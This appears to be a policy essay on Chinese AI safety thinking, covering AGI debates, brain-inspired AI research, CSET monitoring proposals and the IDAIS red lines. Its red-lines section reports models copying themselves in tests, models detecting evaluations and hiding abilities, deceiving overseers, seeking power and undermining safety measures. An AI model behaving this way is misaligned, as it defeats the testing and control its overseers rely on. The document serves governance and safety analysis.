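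His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Logogram is less impressed by the laboratory's plan to "make safe AI" from the start instead of making finished AI safe. The project's main model, SafeWork-R1, learned from examples of step-by-step reasoning and then from rewards for answers a program can check. Developers train other advanced models in much the same way, so the method offers no obvious new guarantee of safety.

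Zhang Bo gives the risks of current AI systems priority over those of distant ones. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines matched human intelligence, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that engineers cannot reliably control or explain neural networks. He proposes a "third generation" of AI that combines the explicit knowledge of early expert systems with today's learning from data. He also wants thorough testing, supervision from research through to use, and international standards. He has said that if machines surpass human intelligence, people will lose control of them and should restrict them. However, he thinks any technical solution would be limited, because a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent and so can never be completely obedient.

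### Company researchers at AGI-Next

The people who build China's models are more concerned with competition. On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI held a meeting in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half the transcript. DeepSeek sent nobody, but the speakers included Zhipu's founder Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team, and Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent.

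Tang expected the next advances to come from models that have memory, keep learning after their initial training and combine sight, sound and text. He said that making models larger still helps, but each increase costs more and improves them less. He proposed measuring how much intelligence a developer gains per unit of investment, and was confident that a new approach would emerge in 2026. Yao Shunyu thought that AI had already begun to teach itself, since some companies retrain models every few hours on user data. He expected change to be gradual.

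The speakers disagreed about whether China would lead. Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China, and said that Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve existing customers while American companies put a huge share into new research. He gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of leading the world in three to five years and called even that very optimistic. Yao Shunyu thought the chances were quite high, but said China needed a breakthrough in lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. If Lin is right, Chinese companies also have little computing power to spare for safety research, though he did not draw that conclusion.

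Risk received less attention than chips and customers. Lin gave the clearest warning from a company researcher, which appears in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) but not in ChinaTalk's shorter version. He said that future AI may decide for itself what to do, which makes "behavioral safety" a bigger problem than content safety. He worried less about a model saying something wrong than about it doing something wrong, such as throwing a bomb into a conference hall. His distinction is useful for talks with China because it separates dangerous actions from the political content that *anquan* also covers.

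Other speakers were more relaxed. Yang quoted an answer from his company's model, Kimi, that humanity should not let fear stop progress toward AGI. Tang thought models might develop self-awareness and that the possibility was worth exploring. In his closing speech, Zhang Bo said people feared conscious machines most, but added that company leaders might not need to think that far ahead and that governing researchers and users mattered more than governing machines. This was milder than his earlier call to restrict machines that surpass humans. He may have changed his mind or adapted his message to an audience of founders.

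### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in a 2025 article for The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods would probably not be enough to produce it. They rejected the claim, which American companies often use to justify fast development, that China will otherwise reach AGI first. They added that Chinese leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a huge state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. The government wanted companies to use AI to raise productivity. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

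Others also find the word "race" misleading. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the New York Times in May 2026 that the two countries had very different goals, according to an extract on the blog New Savanna (2026). Brian Tse has said that the Chinese AI community focuses less on AGI timelines than the American one does, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

In 2022, Hannas and colleagues interpreted the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which aims to make China the world leader by 2030, as preparing for general AI. The plan also seeks a "first mover advantage". They took this to mean a lead that would keep growing, because advanced AI could help build better AI, and warned that too much caution in other countries could give China that advantage.

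This dispute is partly about definitions. Hannas and colleagues count any broadly capable AI as general AI, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mean systems that match or outperform humans on most cognitive tasks. It also matters whether "China" means the state or its companies. Zhipu and Moonshot openly pursue AGI, and by 2019 a Tencent vice president had named it one of his AI laboratory's three strategic directions. The evidence for a state-led race is much weaker, although a government could keep a large project secret for a while.

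Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the United States and China have more room to cooperate than Americans think. If Beijing isn't racing to build AGI, American companies have less reason to skimp on safety, and China would lose less from a slower pace. But a government that doubts AGI is near also has little reason to accept inspections or limits to prevent superintelligence. It has more reason to work on dangers that its widely used AI products could cause now, such as cyberattacks or agents that act against their instructions.

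### Do the statements make an agreement more likely?

MIRI is more hopeful. In April 2026 it published a memo of encouraging statements from Chinese officials and scientists, and updated it in July. MIRI concludes that China has signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to work on global AI governance. The July edition opens with Xi's speech that month at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in which he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

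These statements show that concern about losing control of AI has reached the top of the Chinese government, but they include no official offer to limit China's own development or to let foreigners check compliance. Most were made for foreign or international audiences, so they are better evidence of the position Beijing wants to take in diplomacy than of its priorities at home. MIRI selected them to show a desire for coordination, so they cannot show how often officials speak of AI only as a source of growth.

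Sceptics also object that only a few scientists speak out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and the same few people still appear repeatedly. MIRI names Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan as worried about superhuman AI. Its only quotation from Xue is a complaint that existing agreements on AI are fragmented, though he did co-write the 2023 paper that warned of human extinction. The group's size matters less if its members have access to policymakers, and Carnegie describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. But policymakers may not agree with the scientists who advise them, and advisers who doubt that AGI is near may have the same access.

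A third objection is that people in China cannot freely express pessimism about AI. In *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (March 2026), The New York Times reported that censors had removed posts about crashes involving autonomous driving, and that state media had compared taxi drivers who feared for their jobs to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. China also bans independent trade unions, which in the West are among the loudest critics of AI. Public optimism may therefore partly reflect what people are allowed to say.

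However, the newspaper's examples concern jobs and faulty products, and warnings about catastrophe seem to circulate more freely. In January 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, a US AI company, published an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. The next day the influential WeChat account AI Era summarized it faithfully and earnestly for Chinese readers, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Even criticism closer to economic policy is not entirely taboo. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes members of the Chinese elite who worry about hype, wasted resources and the effects on workers. Censorship is therefore a good reason to distrust measures of public optimism, but it does less to explain why so few scientists talk about extinction.

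Some Chinese writers distrust the warnings. A commentary on the Tsinghua CISS website treats the definition of AI risk as a new area of competition between countries and describes "existential risks" from "frontier models" as an American emphasis. Readers who share this distrust may see a proposal written in those terms as an attempt to set rules that suit American companies, even if Yao or Zeng would sign it.

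Official attitudes can also change quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Chinese AI policy as cycling between control and growth, depending on the state of the economy and how confident leaders are in the country's technology. By July 2025, DeepSeek's success had restored their confidence, but the economy was still weak. The two factors were pulling policy in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, and Carnegie expected Beijing's next moves to be harder than ever to predict.

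## China's brain-inspired AI research and proposals to monitor and engage it

Several Chinese scientists who warn about general AI are also trying to build it by copying the brain. Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun and Xu Bo work on brain-inspired AI, and Xu's Institute of Automation is one of China's main centres for this research. Foreign governments have designed most of their safety measures for language models, so an agreement based on those measures might not cover everything that Chinese laboratories build.

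Much of the English-language evidence on this research comes from four studies published between 2020 and 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang wrote all four with various co-authors. Hannas used to be the CIA's senior expert on analysing China from public sources, and all four studies recommend more analysis of that kind.

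### Three meanings of "brain-inspired"

*China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three levels of brain-inspired AI. At the most basic level, all AI qualifies because the idea of intelligence comes from brains. At the "weak" level, researchers try to reproduce a mental skill, such as recalling one thing by association with another, whether or not the program works as a brain does. At the "strong" level, researchers describe processes in real brains mathematically and run those descriptions on a computer to reproduce the behaviour. "Strong" here means close to biology and is unrelated to "strong AI" in Zeng and Sun's survey.

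Spiking neural networks are the main software of the strong approach. Neuromorphic chips are hardware that imitates the brain's circuits. Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip can run both spiking networks and ordinary ones. The largest Chinese machine that Hannas and colleagues described in 2022 was the Darwin Mouse in Zhejiang province. It links 792 chips to simulate about 120 million neurons and 100 billion synapses (the connections between neurons), roughly as many as a mouse has. It uses only 350 to 500 watts.

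Connectomics, the mapping of neural connections, gives designers of brain-inspired AI a wiring pattern to copy. In 2020 the most complete maps covered the 302 neurons of a roundworm and about 25,000 neurons of a fly, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. Chinese teams have studied zebrafish larvae extensively because the larvae are transparent enough for researchers to watch neurons in the living animal. Fish brains differ so much from mammal brains that the results may not apply to humans.

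Brain-computer interfaces pass signals between a brain and a computer. Chinese researchers mostly use electrodes on the scalp, which are safe but pick up a blurred signal. Some developers want to enhance healthy people as well as treat patients. These interfaces matter less to the safety measures discussed here than the other lines of work, because an interface is not in itself an AI that could escape human control.

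Cognitive modelling means reproducing a particular mental ability, such as attention, planning or "theory of mind" (working out what others believe and want). It can be weak or strong, depending on how closely the model follows the brain.

### How BrainCog differs from a language model

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zeng's laboratory is using spiking neural networks to build a platform for general AI. Its software, BrainCog, is a free toolkit of model neurons, learning rules and simulated brain regions that other researchers can combine.

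A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. These pass through many layers, which calculate how the tokens relate to one another, and the model then gives a probability for every possible next token. In training, an algorithm called backpropagation compares the prediction with the real text, works backwards through the layers and slightly adjusts the strength of each connection. These strengths normally stay fixed after training.

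A spiking network starts by turning its input into pulses over time. A bright point in an image might produce many pulses and a dark one few. Each neuron keeps a running total of the pulses it receives, and the total leaks away between them. A common simplified rule is

v(t) = λ·v(t−1) + Σ wᵢ·sᵢ(t)

where v is the running total, λ is the fraction that survives from one time step to the next, sᵢ is 1 if input i fires and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the strength of that connection. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its total goes back to zero.

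Whether the neuron fires depends on the timing of its inputs. Suppose the threshold is 1, half the total survives each step, and two inputs each have a strength of 0.6. If both arrive together, the total is 1.2 and the neuron fires. If the second arrives one step later, the total is only 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and the neuron doesn't fire.

Spiking networks can also learn by a rule that neuroscientists found in real brains. A connection grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after. Each change depends only on the two connected neurons, so the network doesn't need a separate training phase and could in principle keep learning while in use. BrainCog's users can join several networks, each modelled on a brain region, into a system that perceives, decides and acts.

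In practice the gap is narrower, because researchers still train many spiking networks with an adapted form of backpropagation. The expected benefits are also mostly unproven. Hannas and colleagues listed learning from a single exposure and using little computing power among the aims of brain-inspired AI, but cited a warning from the neuroscientist Christof Koch that hardware and algorithms seriously limit both aims.

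### State support since 2006

The Chinese government backed brain science long before it had a policy on AI. Its science plan for 2006 to 2020 listed "brain science and cognition" as one of eight priorities for basic research. In 2012 the Chinese Academy of Sciences began a ten-year, 600 million yuan (about $84 million) project to map brain functions, and in 2015 it added brain-inspired AI to the project.

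The China Brain Project followed in March 2016, as part of the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020. Its planners describe it as "one body, two wings". The body is research on how the brain produces thought. One wing is the treatment of brain disease, and the other is brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces. In July 2016 the government's plan for science and technology ranked brain science and brain-inspired research fourth among its major projects. AI was not on the list.

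China gave AI its own national plan in 2017, and brain research had a large place in it. Two of the plan's eight areas of basic theory were brain-like computing and "hybrid" intelligence that combines people and machines. In 2018, the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, created a funding category for AI inspired by neuroscience.

The Brain Project and the current five-year plan both run until 2030. In their recommendations for the plan, Party leaders named brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI as new sources of growth. Both are closer to yielding products than research on how the brain thinks is.

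Nobody outside the government seems to know how much China spends on brain-inspired AI research. Hannas and colleagues could not calculate even the science foundation's share. In the incomplete records they later compiled, the foundation's ordinary grants for combined AI and brain research came to about $8.1 million in 2018, or roughly $118,000 per project. That same year, a brain-intelligence park near Shanghai had a budget of $1.5 billion. Any estimate of the total therefore depends heavily on whether it includes buildings and industrial development.

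### How much research there is

For the 2020 study, Hannas and colleagues read government plans and scientists' articles and searched a large database of Chinese journals. They found 561 papers on brain-inspired AI from 2010 to 2019, with the yearly number rising from 8 to 112. They concluded that the programme was genuine and deserved "respect and cooperation", but they saw no sign of a breakthrough and thought China unlikely to reach AGI soon.

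They also argued that China had combined brain science with computing before it concentrated on AI. The 30 brain-related institutes on their list had an average founding year of 2013, compared with 2017 for new AI colleges and institutes. The comparison is weak evidence because the data on AI institutes covered only 2015 to 2019, so their average had to fall within those years. The order in which the government issued its plans is better evidence.

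In 2023 CSET looked for research on abilities that a general AI would need. The team searched journal databases and the internet for a dozen topics, using Chinese and English terms, and had an expert remove irrelevant results. They then searched for more work by the authors they had found. The searches produced 850 papers, most from 2018 to 2022. The team concluded that China's claim to be working toward general AI was genuine and that foreign scientists supported the research but did not drive it.

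The 850 papers include ordinary machine learning research aimed at human-like skills as well as work on copying the brain, and one of the team's topics covered language models. The team left out thousands of papers on routine applications, such as self-driving cars, so the collection can't show what share of Chinese AI research is about general AI.

The team attributed 587 of the papers, or 70%, to five institutions in Beijing. But 587 is the sum of the institutions' separate totals, so papers with authors at two of them were probably counted twice, which would make the true share smaller. Beijing is still clearly the main centre, and a foreign institute looking for partners could reach much of the field there.

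### The 2020 survey of scientists

A survey in the 2020 study produced the most encouraging figure for cooperation. Between 5 January and 4 March 2020, Hannas and colleagues sent 42 questions in Chinese to 390 specialists in brain-inspired AI and 452 "generalists" in AI or neuroscience, and recorded the answers anonymously. Only 49 people completed the survey, 24 of them specialists. The reminders went out during the Chinese New Year holiday, while Covid-19 was spreading.

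| Result | Specialists (24) | Generalists (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI will lead to AGI | 83% | 64% |
| There is no concern about AI safety in China | 33% | 12% |
| Concern is moderate | 63% | 80% |
| Concern is significant | 4% | 8% |

Forty-seven respondents (96%) said the world needs international structures and agreements to keep the next generation of AI safe. The result is too lopsided to be due to chance, but about 94% of those invited never finished the survey, and scientists who like working with foreigners were probably more willing to answer an American university. Of those who finished, 86% had studied or worked abroad, and 88% called foreign collaboration important to their research. Hannas and colleagues therefore overstated the result when they wrote that "Chinese scientists" agree almost unanimously. Respondents could also say yes without giving anything up, as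 with the question about mandatory frameworks in the 2023 CLAI poll.

Hannas and colleagues also misread the answers on concern when they wrote of the specialists' "lesser concern with AI safety". The question was about the general level of concern in China, not the respondent's own, so a specialist who worried a great deal but thought nobody else did would have answered "no concern". Two thirds of the specialists saw moderate or significant concern in China in early 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

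### Chinese critiques of language models

The January 2025 study examines why Chinese scientists look for routes to general AI other than language models. It quotes Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, who compares progress in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. In his view, such models have no real understanding of cause and effect, and making them larger won't provide it. Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, says they need too much data and computing power, lose old knowledge when they learn something new, and can't recognize their own errors.

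Others want to build on language models rather than abandon them. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thinks larger models still have far to go, but that human-level AI must also act in the physical world. Huang expects general AI to combine language models, robots that learn by acting, and brain-inspired methods. Xu Bo and the neuroscientist Pu Muming suggest that biological learning rules could improve or replace backpropagation, which uses a lot of computing power.

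Hannas and colleagues checked these statements against published research. They found 78 papers, kept 63, and listed 24 as examples of work on the weaknesses of language models. Several of the 24 appear from their titles to be about improving language models. One covers more efficient ways to adapt a trained model, and another covers fitting models to specialised subjects. The list shows that Chinese researchers know the weaknesses, but not that most of them have chosen an alternative to language models.

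In May 2023, Beijing's city government published a plan for general AI. Four of the five items in its technology section were about large language models, and the fifth called for "new paths", including brain-inspired AI.

Hannas and colleagues warn that US companies have bet almost everything on language models and that China's broader approach may give it an advantage. They compare this with the solar panel industry, which China came to dominate after early state support. But solar panels already worked when China invested in them, whereas nobody has yet built a general AI by copying the brain. They also call efforts to fix language models' reasoning and false statements mere patches. Models have since become far better at mathematics and long software tasks, so this part of the critique looks weaker than it did in January 2025.

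### The watchboard and the case for contact

All four studies recommend monitoring, but they differ on whether Americans should also work with Chinese scientists.

| Study | Monitoring | Engagement | Other advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Create a central US government body of open-source specialists, possibly outside the intelligence agencies, to track China's AI, its foreign acquisitions and other risky technologies | Answer Chinese scientists' support for safety agreements with genuine efforts at solutions all sides can accept; identify scientists who can reach political leaders or sway colleagues | None |
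| 2022 | Expand a pilot "watchboard" with a team of about eleven | No separate recommendation, though one team member would deal with US and foreign experts | Beware of China's skill at adopting foreign inventions |
| 2023 | Automate the searches and find an institution to sponsor them; set up a professional open-source staff shared by government, universities and policy institutes | Welcome contact with Chinese researchers and use existing links for outreach on shared concerns, including AI safety; keep each country's research visible to the other | Avoid an unrestrained race, but also one-sided limits or ethics rules and agreements that nobody can verify |
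| 2025 | Monitor Chinese technical developments through open sources | None | Support several approaches to general AI, not language models alone |

The watchboard is a warning system modelled on those that intelligence services use for weapons. Hannas and colleagues built a database of Chinese institutions and scientists and drew up three lists: general warning signs, worrying research topics, and keywords in both languages. Software regularly searches the database, scientific literature, news and the internet for the keywords and alerts an analyst to any matches. The warning signs include bigger budgets, the "disappearance" of well-known researchers and an increase in research on monkeys. The system does not yet measure how close China is to general AI.

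They described two early trials. In the first, they found signs that Xiamen University was returning to AGI research after an earlier project ended, but they found no active programme. They consider the second, in Wuhan, a failure. A Wuhan professor had received a brain-mapping grant of $10.2 million, almost 90 times the usual size, but they set it aside as an outlier. They also overlooked a large AI computing centre that opened there in May 2021. The Institute of Automation used the centre to develop Zidong Taichu, a model inspired by OpenAI's GPT-3. This model was the most important development they missed, although it was not a brain-inspired system.

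Hannas and colleagues gave ten reasons for the watchboard, only one of which was that it could reveal opportunities to work with China on safety. Another was that accurate information could prevent a needless arms race. They cited the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, when fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead contributed to an American missile build-up. The same argument would apply to China, which, according to the study, has monitored foreign science from public sources since 1958, on a far larger scale than the United States has.

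Monitoring can also make engagement harder. The watchboard's warning signs include AI safety research and "attention to the control problem", presumably because a laboratory that works on controlling general AI may be close to building it. A Chinese institute that took foreign advice and published more safety research would then look more threatening. The 2023 study recommends that Americans "capture" and "prioritize" Chinese scientists' foreign links before using them for outreach. A scientist who learned of this might well suspect that an invitation to discuss safety was intelligence work. Having separate institutions handle monitoring and engagement would reduce the problem, but none of the four studies proposes this.

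### Could safety rules miss a brain-like system?

Many rules for advanced AI depend on how much computation a developer used for training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Researchers in brain-inspired AI hope to build systems that learn from a few examples, and such a system could become dangerous well below that threshold. A system that kept learning while in use could also change after its developer had reported how much computation its training took. Some proposals for verifying an agreement rely on counting ordinary AI chips, which would leave out neuromorphic chips.

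Safety tests could have a similar gap. Testers usually type questions into a model and judge the answers, for instance to see whether it will help someone make a biological weapon. A spiking network that steers a robot may not use language, so testers could not assess its behavior this way.

This gap in the rules is not yet an urgent danger. The leading Chinese systems of 2026, from companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are language models, and ordinary thresholds and tests can deal with them. None of the four CSET studies describes a spiking network that matches a language model across a wide range of tasks. The Darwin Mouse has as many simulated neurons as a mouse, but without the right connections, those neurons would not reproduce a mouse's behavior.

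The best evidence that brain-inspired methods can approach language models comes from SpikingBrain, a hybrid that researchers at the Institute of Automation released in September 2025. It is a pair of language models that use spike-like signals to save computing power. The researchers converted an existing open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than starting from a simulated brain, and retrained it on a comparatively small amount of text. They reported results close to those of ordinary open models. If brain-inspired AI develops in this way, testers could still question it in words, but the amount of training computation would become a poorer guide to its abilities.

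Negotiators can allow for this with little effort by defining limits by what a system can do as well as how its developer trained it. The EU partly does this, since its Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

### Moral machines and built-in values

Zeng also favors copying the brain because he believes that only AI which mirrors the brain's structure, and the way evolution shaped it, can be "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans". He argues that today's models process information about right and wrong without understanding it. A machine would first need a sense of self, so that it could tell itself from others. It could then learn to work out what others think and feel, share their feelings, and come to care about their welfare. Such a machine would have its own reason not to harm people, even in unforeseen situations where rules imposed from outside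 can fail.

Zeng's laboratory has begun with the early steps. In 2023 it published a spiking network with a simple theory of mind, which helped software agents in games predict what others would do. According to the paper's title, this improved both "cooperation and competition". That is also the main difficulty with the proposal, because an agent that understands people well can deceive them as easily as help them. Zeng's argument depends on the later step, from understanding feelings to caring about them, and psychopaths show that even humans can understand feelings without caring about them.

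A sense of self might also make AI more dangerous. Fang Binxing fears that AI could harm people to defend its "right to survive", and this concern applies more to a machine that has a self. Copying human moral judgement would also be difficult, because neuroscientists do not know how the brain produces it. Pu compares the state of brain science with that of physics in 1900. Even a perfect copy would not guarantee good behaviour, since people with healthy brains also do terrible things.

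Zhu wants a general AI to set its own tasks and to be "value-driven" instead of "data-driven", with values guiding what it explores and learns. This plan doesn't depend on simulating neurons. His institute's test for general AI scores a system both on its abilities, such as vision and language, and on its values, which range from basic self-interest to the interests of a group.

Hannas and colleagues say Zhu's method would replace the usual way of making language models behave, in which developers correct bad answers one by one and hope the corrections carry over to new questions. They cite a study in which a model judged the same moral dilemma differently in different languages, but they offer no evidence that Zhu's method avoids this weakness. A score on a test of values shows how a system behaved during the test, and a system that chooses its own tasks will meet many situations that no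 test included.

Hannas and colleagues also see a political purpose. They argue that general AI "driven by socialist Party values" would let China's leaders have the technology without fearing that it might undermine them. Censorship gives the leaders a clear motive to want such AI, and Zhu says that large models must understand human values before China can rely on them in areas important to the economy and people's livelihoods. But the link to Party ideology is Hannas and colleagues' inference, because in the passages they quote Zhu speaks of human values and trust, not of the Party. If they are right, a Chinese laboratory could solve the technical problem of giving AI stable values and foreign governments might still not want to use the result. Those governments could still learn from the method, since a technique that reliably instils one set of values might work for another.

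## Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

Chinese and Western scientists have signed five joint statements on extreme risks from AI since 2023, one at each meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Most IDAIS participants are computer scientists. In the older Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, foreign-policy and security experts discuss AI in war and crises. Participants in both series speak only for themselves, so their influence depends on whether officials and companies adopt their proposals.

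### Five meetings, from Oxford to London

Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. They were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The forum began inside FAR.AI, a US research non-profit. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* recounts the forum's history.

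The signatory numbers below count the names on the organisers' page, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four original conveners.

| Meeting | Conveners or hosts | Signatories | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | The four conveners, with Russell's research centre, FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation | 19 | Registration and audits of powerful models; more spending on safety |
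| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, then part of FAR.AI | 24 | Five red lines, with international audits |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute | 31 | Emergency planning, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32 | Testing and monitoring of models, verifiable red lines, AI that is safe by design |
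| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | The four conveners and others | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Oxford signatories' statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), recommends mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, including copies of open-source models, so that governments know who is building powerful AI. Governments would also monitor large data centres, and independent auditors would examine frontier models. The statement asks developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety work in at least the same proportion. It also calls for red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one, along with all its copies,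 but does not define the lines.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and defined five red lines for AI. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also proposed that every country register its largest models and training runs and adopt compatible rules. International auditors would assess those rules, and access to global markets would depend on the result. American and Chinese regulators would both have to accept outside inspection, which neither government has offered. The signatories included the chairman, founding chairman and director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). A year later, the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to send it controlled technology.

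The Venice signatories, who included the former Irish president Mary Robinson, considered how countries might do this. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urges states to prepare for emergencies, support AI safety institutes and fund independent research on verification. Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross red lines such as the five set in Beijing. An international body would coordinate the work and could later set verification standards, according to extracts in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Noema, Berggruen Institute).

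The Shanghai statement focused on deception. Its signatories wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' safety measures. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. The signatories' requests differed less from earlier ones. Jin credits the Shanghai statement with the first global call to keep AI under human control, but the Oxford signatories had asked for sufficient human control almost two years earlier.

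The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused on the threat from attackers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a Chinese report from the institute Zhang founded, summarises its warning that groups with limited technical skill and no state backing could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. The two governments could discuss this more easily than inspection of their own laboratories, because both would be defending themselves against a third party.

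### Could anyone observe a breach of the Beijing red lines?

Three of the five lines, those on replication, cyberattacks and deception, forbid a system from being able to do something. The line on power forbids certain actions, and the line on weapons concerns how much a system helps people develop them. A test of ability can therefore reveal a breach of some of the lines, but not all five, before any harm occurs.

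No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Researchers can test copying fairly easily by giving a model access to a computer and checking whether a second working copy is running at the end. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University reports that 11 of 32 open-source models in one set of tests could copy themselves autonomously. On a literal reading, those 11 had already exceeded this limit, and nobody can recall every copy of a model that anyone can download. But if a researcher tells a model to copy itself, the test doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted.

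Self-improvement is much harder for outsiders to observe because it would happen on a developer's own computers. The line also covers creating new systems that are at least as capable, but a company that let AI do most of its research could still claim to have approved and assisted the work. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from the civil society groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Such a limit would require inspectors with access to a developer's internal records.

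Under the line on power seeking, no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". Testers can record whether an agent gives itself more access to a computer network than its task requires, but they can't tell when an increase becomes undue, because the signatories set no threshold. An agent that persuades its user to give it a larger budget might be seeking power or just doing its job. This line needs rewriting more than the other four before anyone could enforce it.

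No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), several companies added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. The most direct test would compare how well people do laboratory tasks with and without the model. Such trials are slow, and researchers have to use harmless substitutes for the real materials. Researchers can use them to estimate how much a model helps, but would still have to agree on what counts as "substantially".

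**Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out a cyberattack by itself that causes serious financial losses or similar harm. This is the second-easiest ability to test, after copying, because researchers can build a realistic network and let a model attack it. One AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. Real attacks also leave evidence, but investigators must work out how much the AI did without its human operators to judge whether an attack crosses the line. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) mentions attacks in late 2025 that used Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, and were allegedly carried out by a Chinese state-sponsored group.

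**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. Researchers can catch failed attempts, such as when a model gives one answer and records a different plan in its notes, but a system that deceived everyone would pass the test. The Office of the Chair reports that some models can already tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This also weakens tests for the other four lines, since a model might, for example, hide its skill at cyberattacks.

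Shanghai AI Laboratory has turned several of these ideas into measurable thresholds. Its 2025 framework with Concordia AI sets red lines and lower warning levels for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, self-replication and deception. The laboratory then tested 18 models and reported that none had crossed a red line. The Fudan result on replication sounds much more alarming, presumably because the two groups used different models and thresholds. An international agreement would need to specify a single test and threshold. Otherwise, each country could choose the version its own models passed.

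Concordia AI also monitors models itself. According to a May 2026 headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse are improving while safety against loss of control is stagnating. If so, models are doing better on the two lines about human attackers than on the three about AI acting against people's wishes.

### The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has met 14 times since October 2019 and produced three reports on AI terms. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the American hosts attribute the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", since both governments saw that AI could cause an unintended escalation. The hosts also value discussing new problems before governments have fixed their positions. This helps because officials find it harder to change a position once they have defended it in public.

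In June 2026, a month after Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, the Tsinghua side published five essays in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026). Xiao Qian recommends closer communication about major AI incidents, joint discussions of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cybersecurity. She gives priority to cyberattacks and biological risks, citing the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The London scientists had chosen the same two dangers in April.

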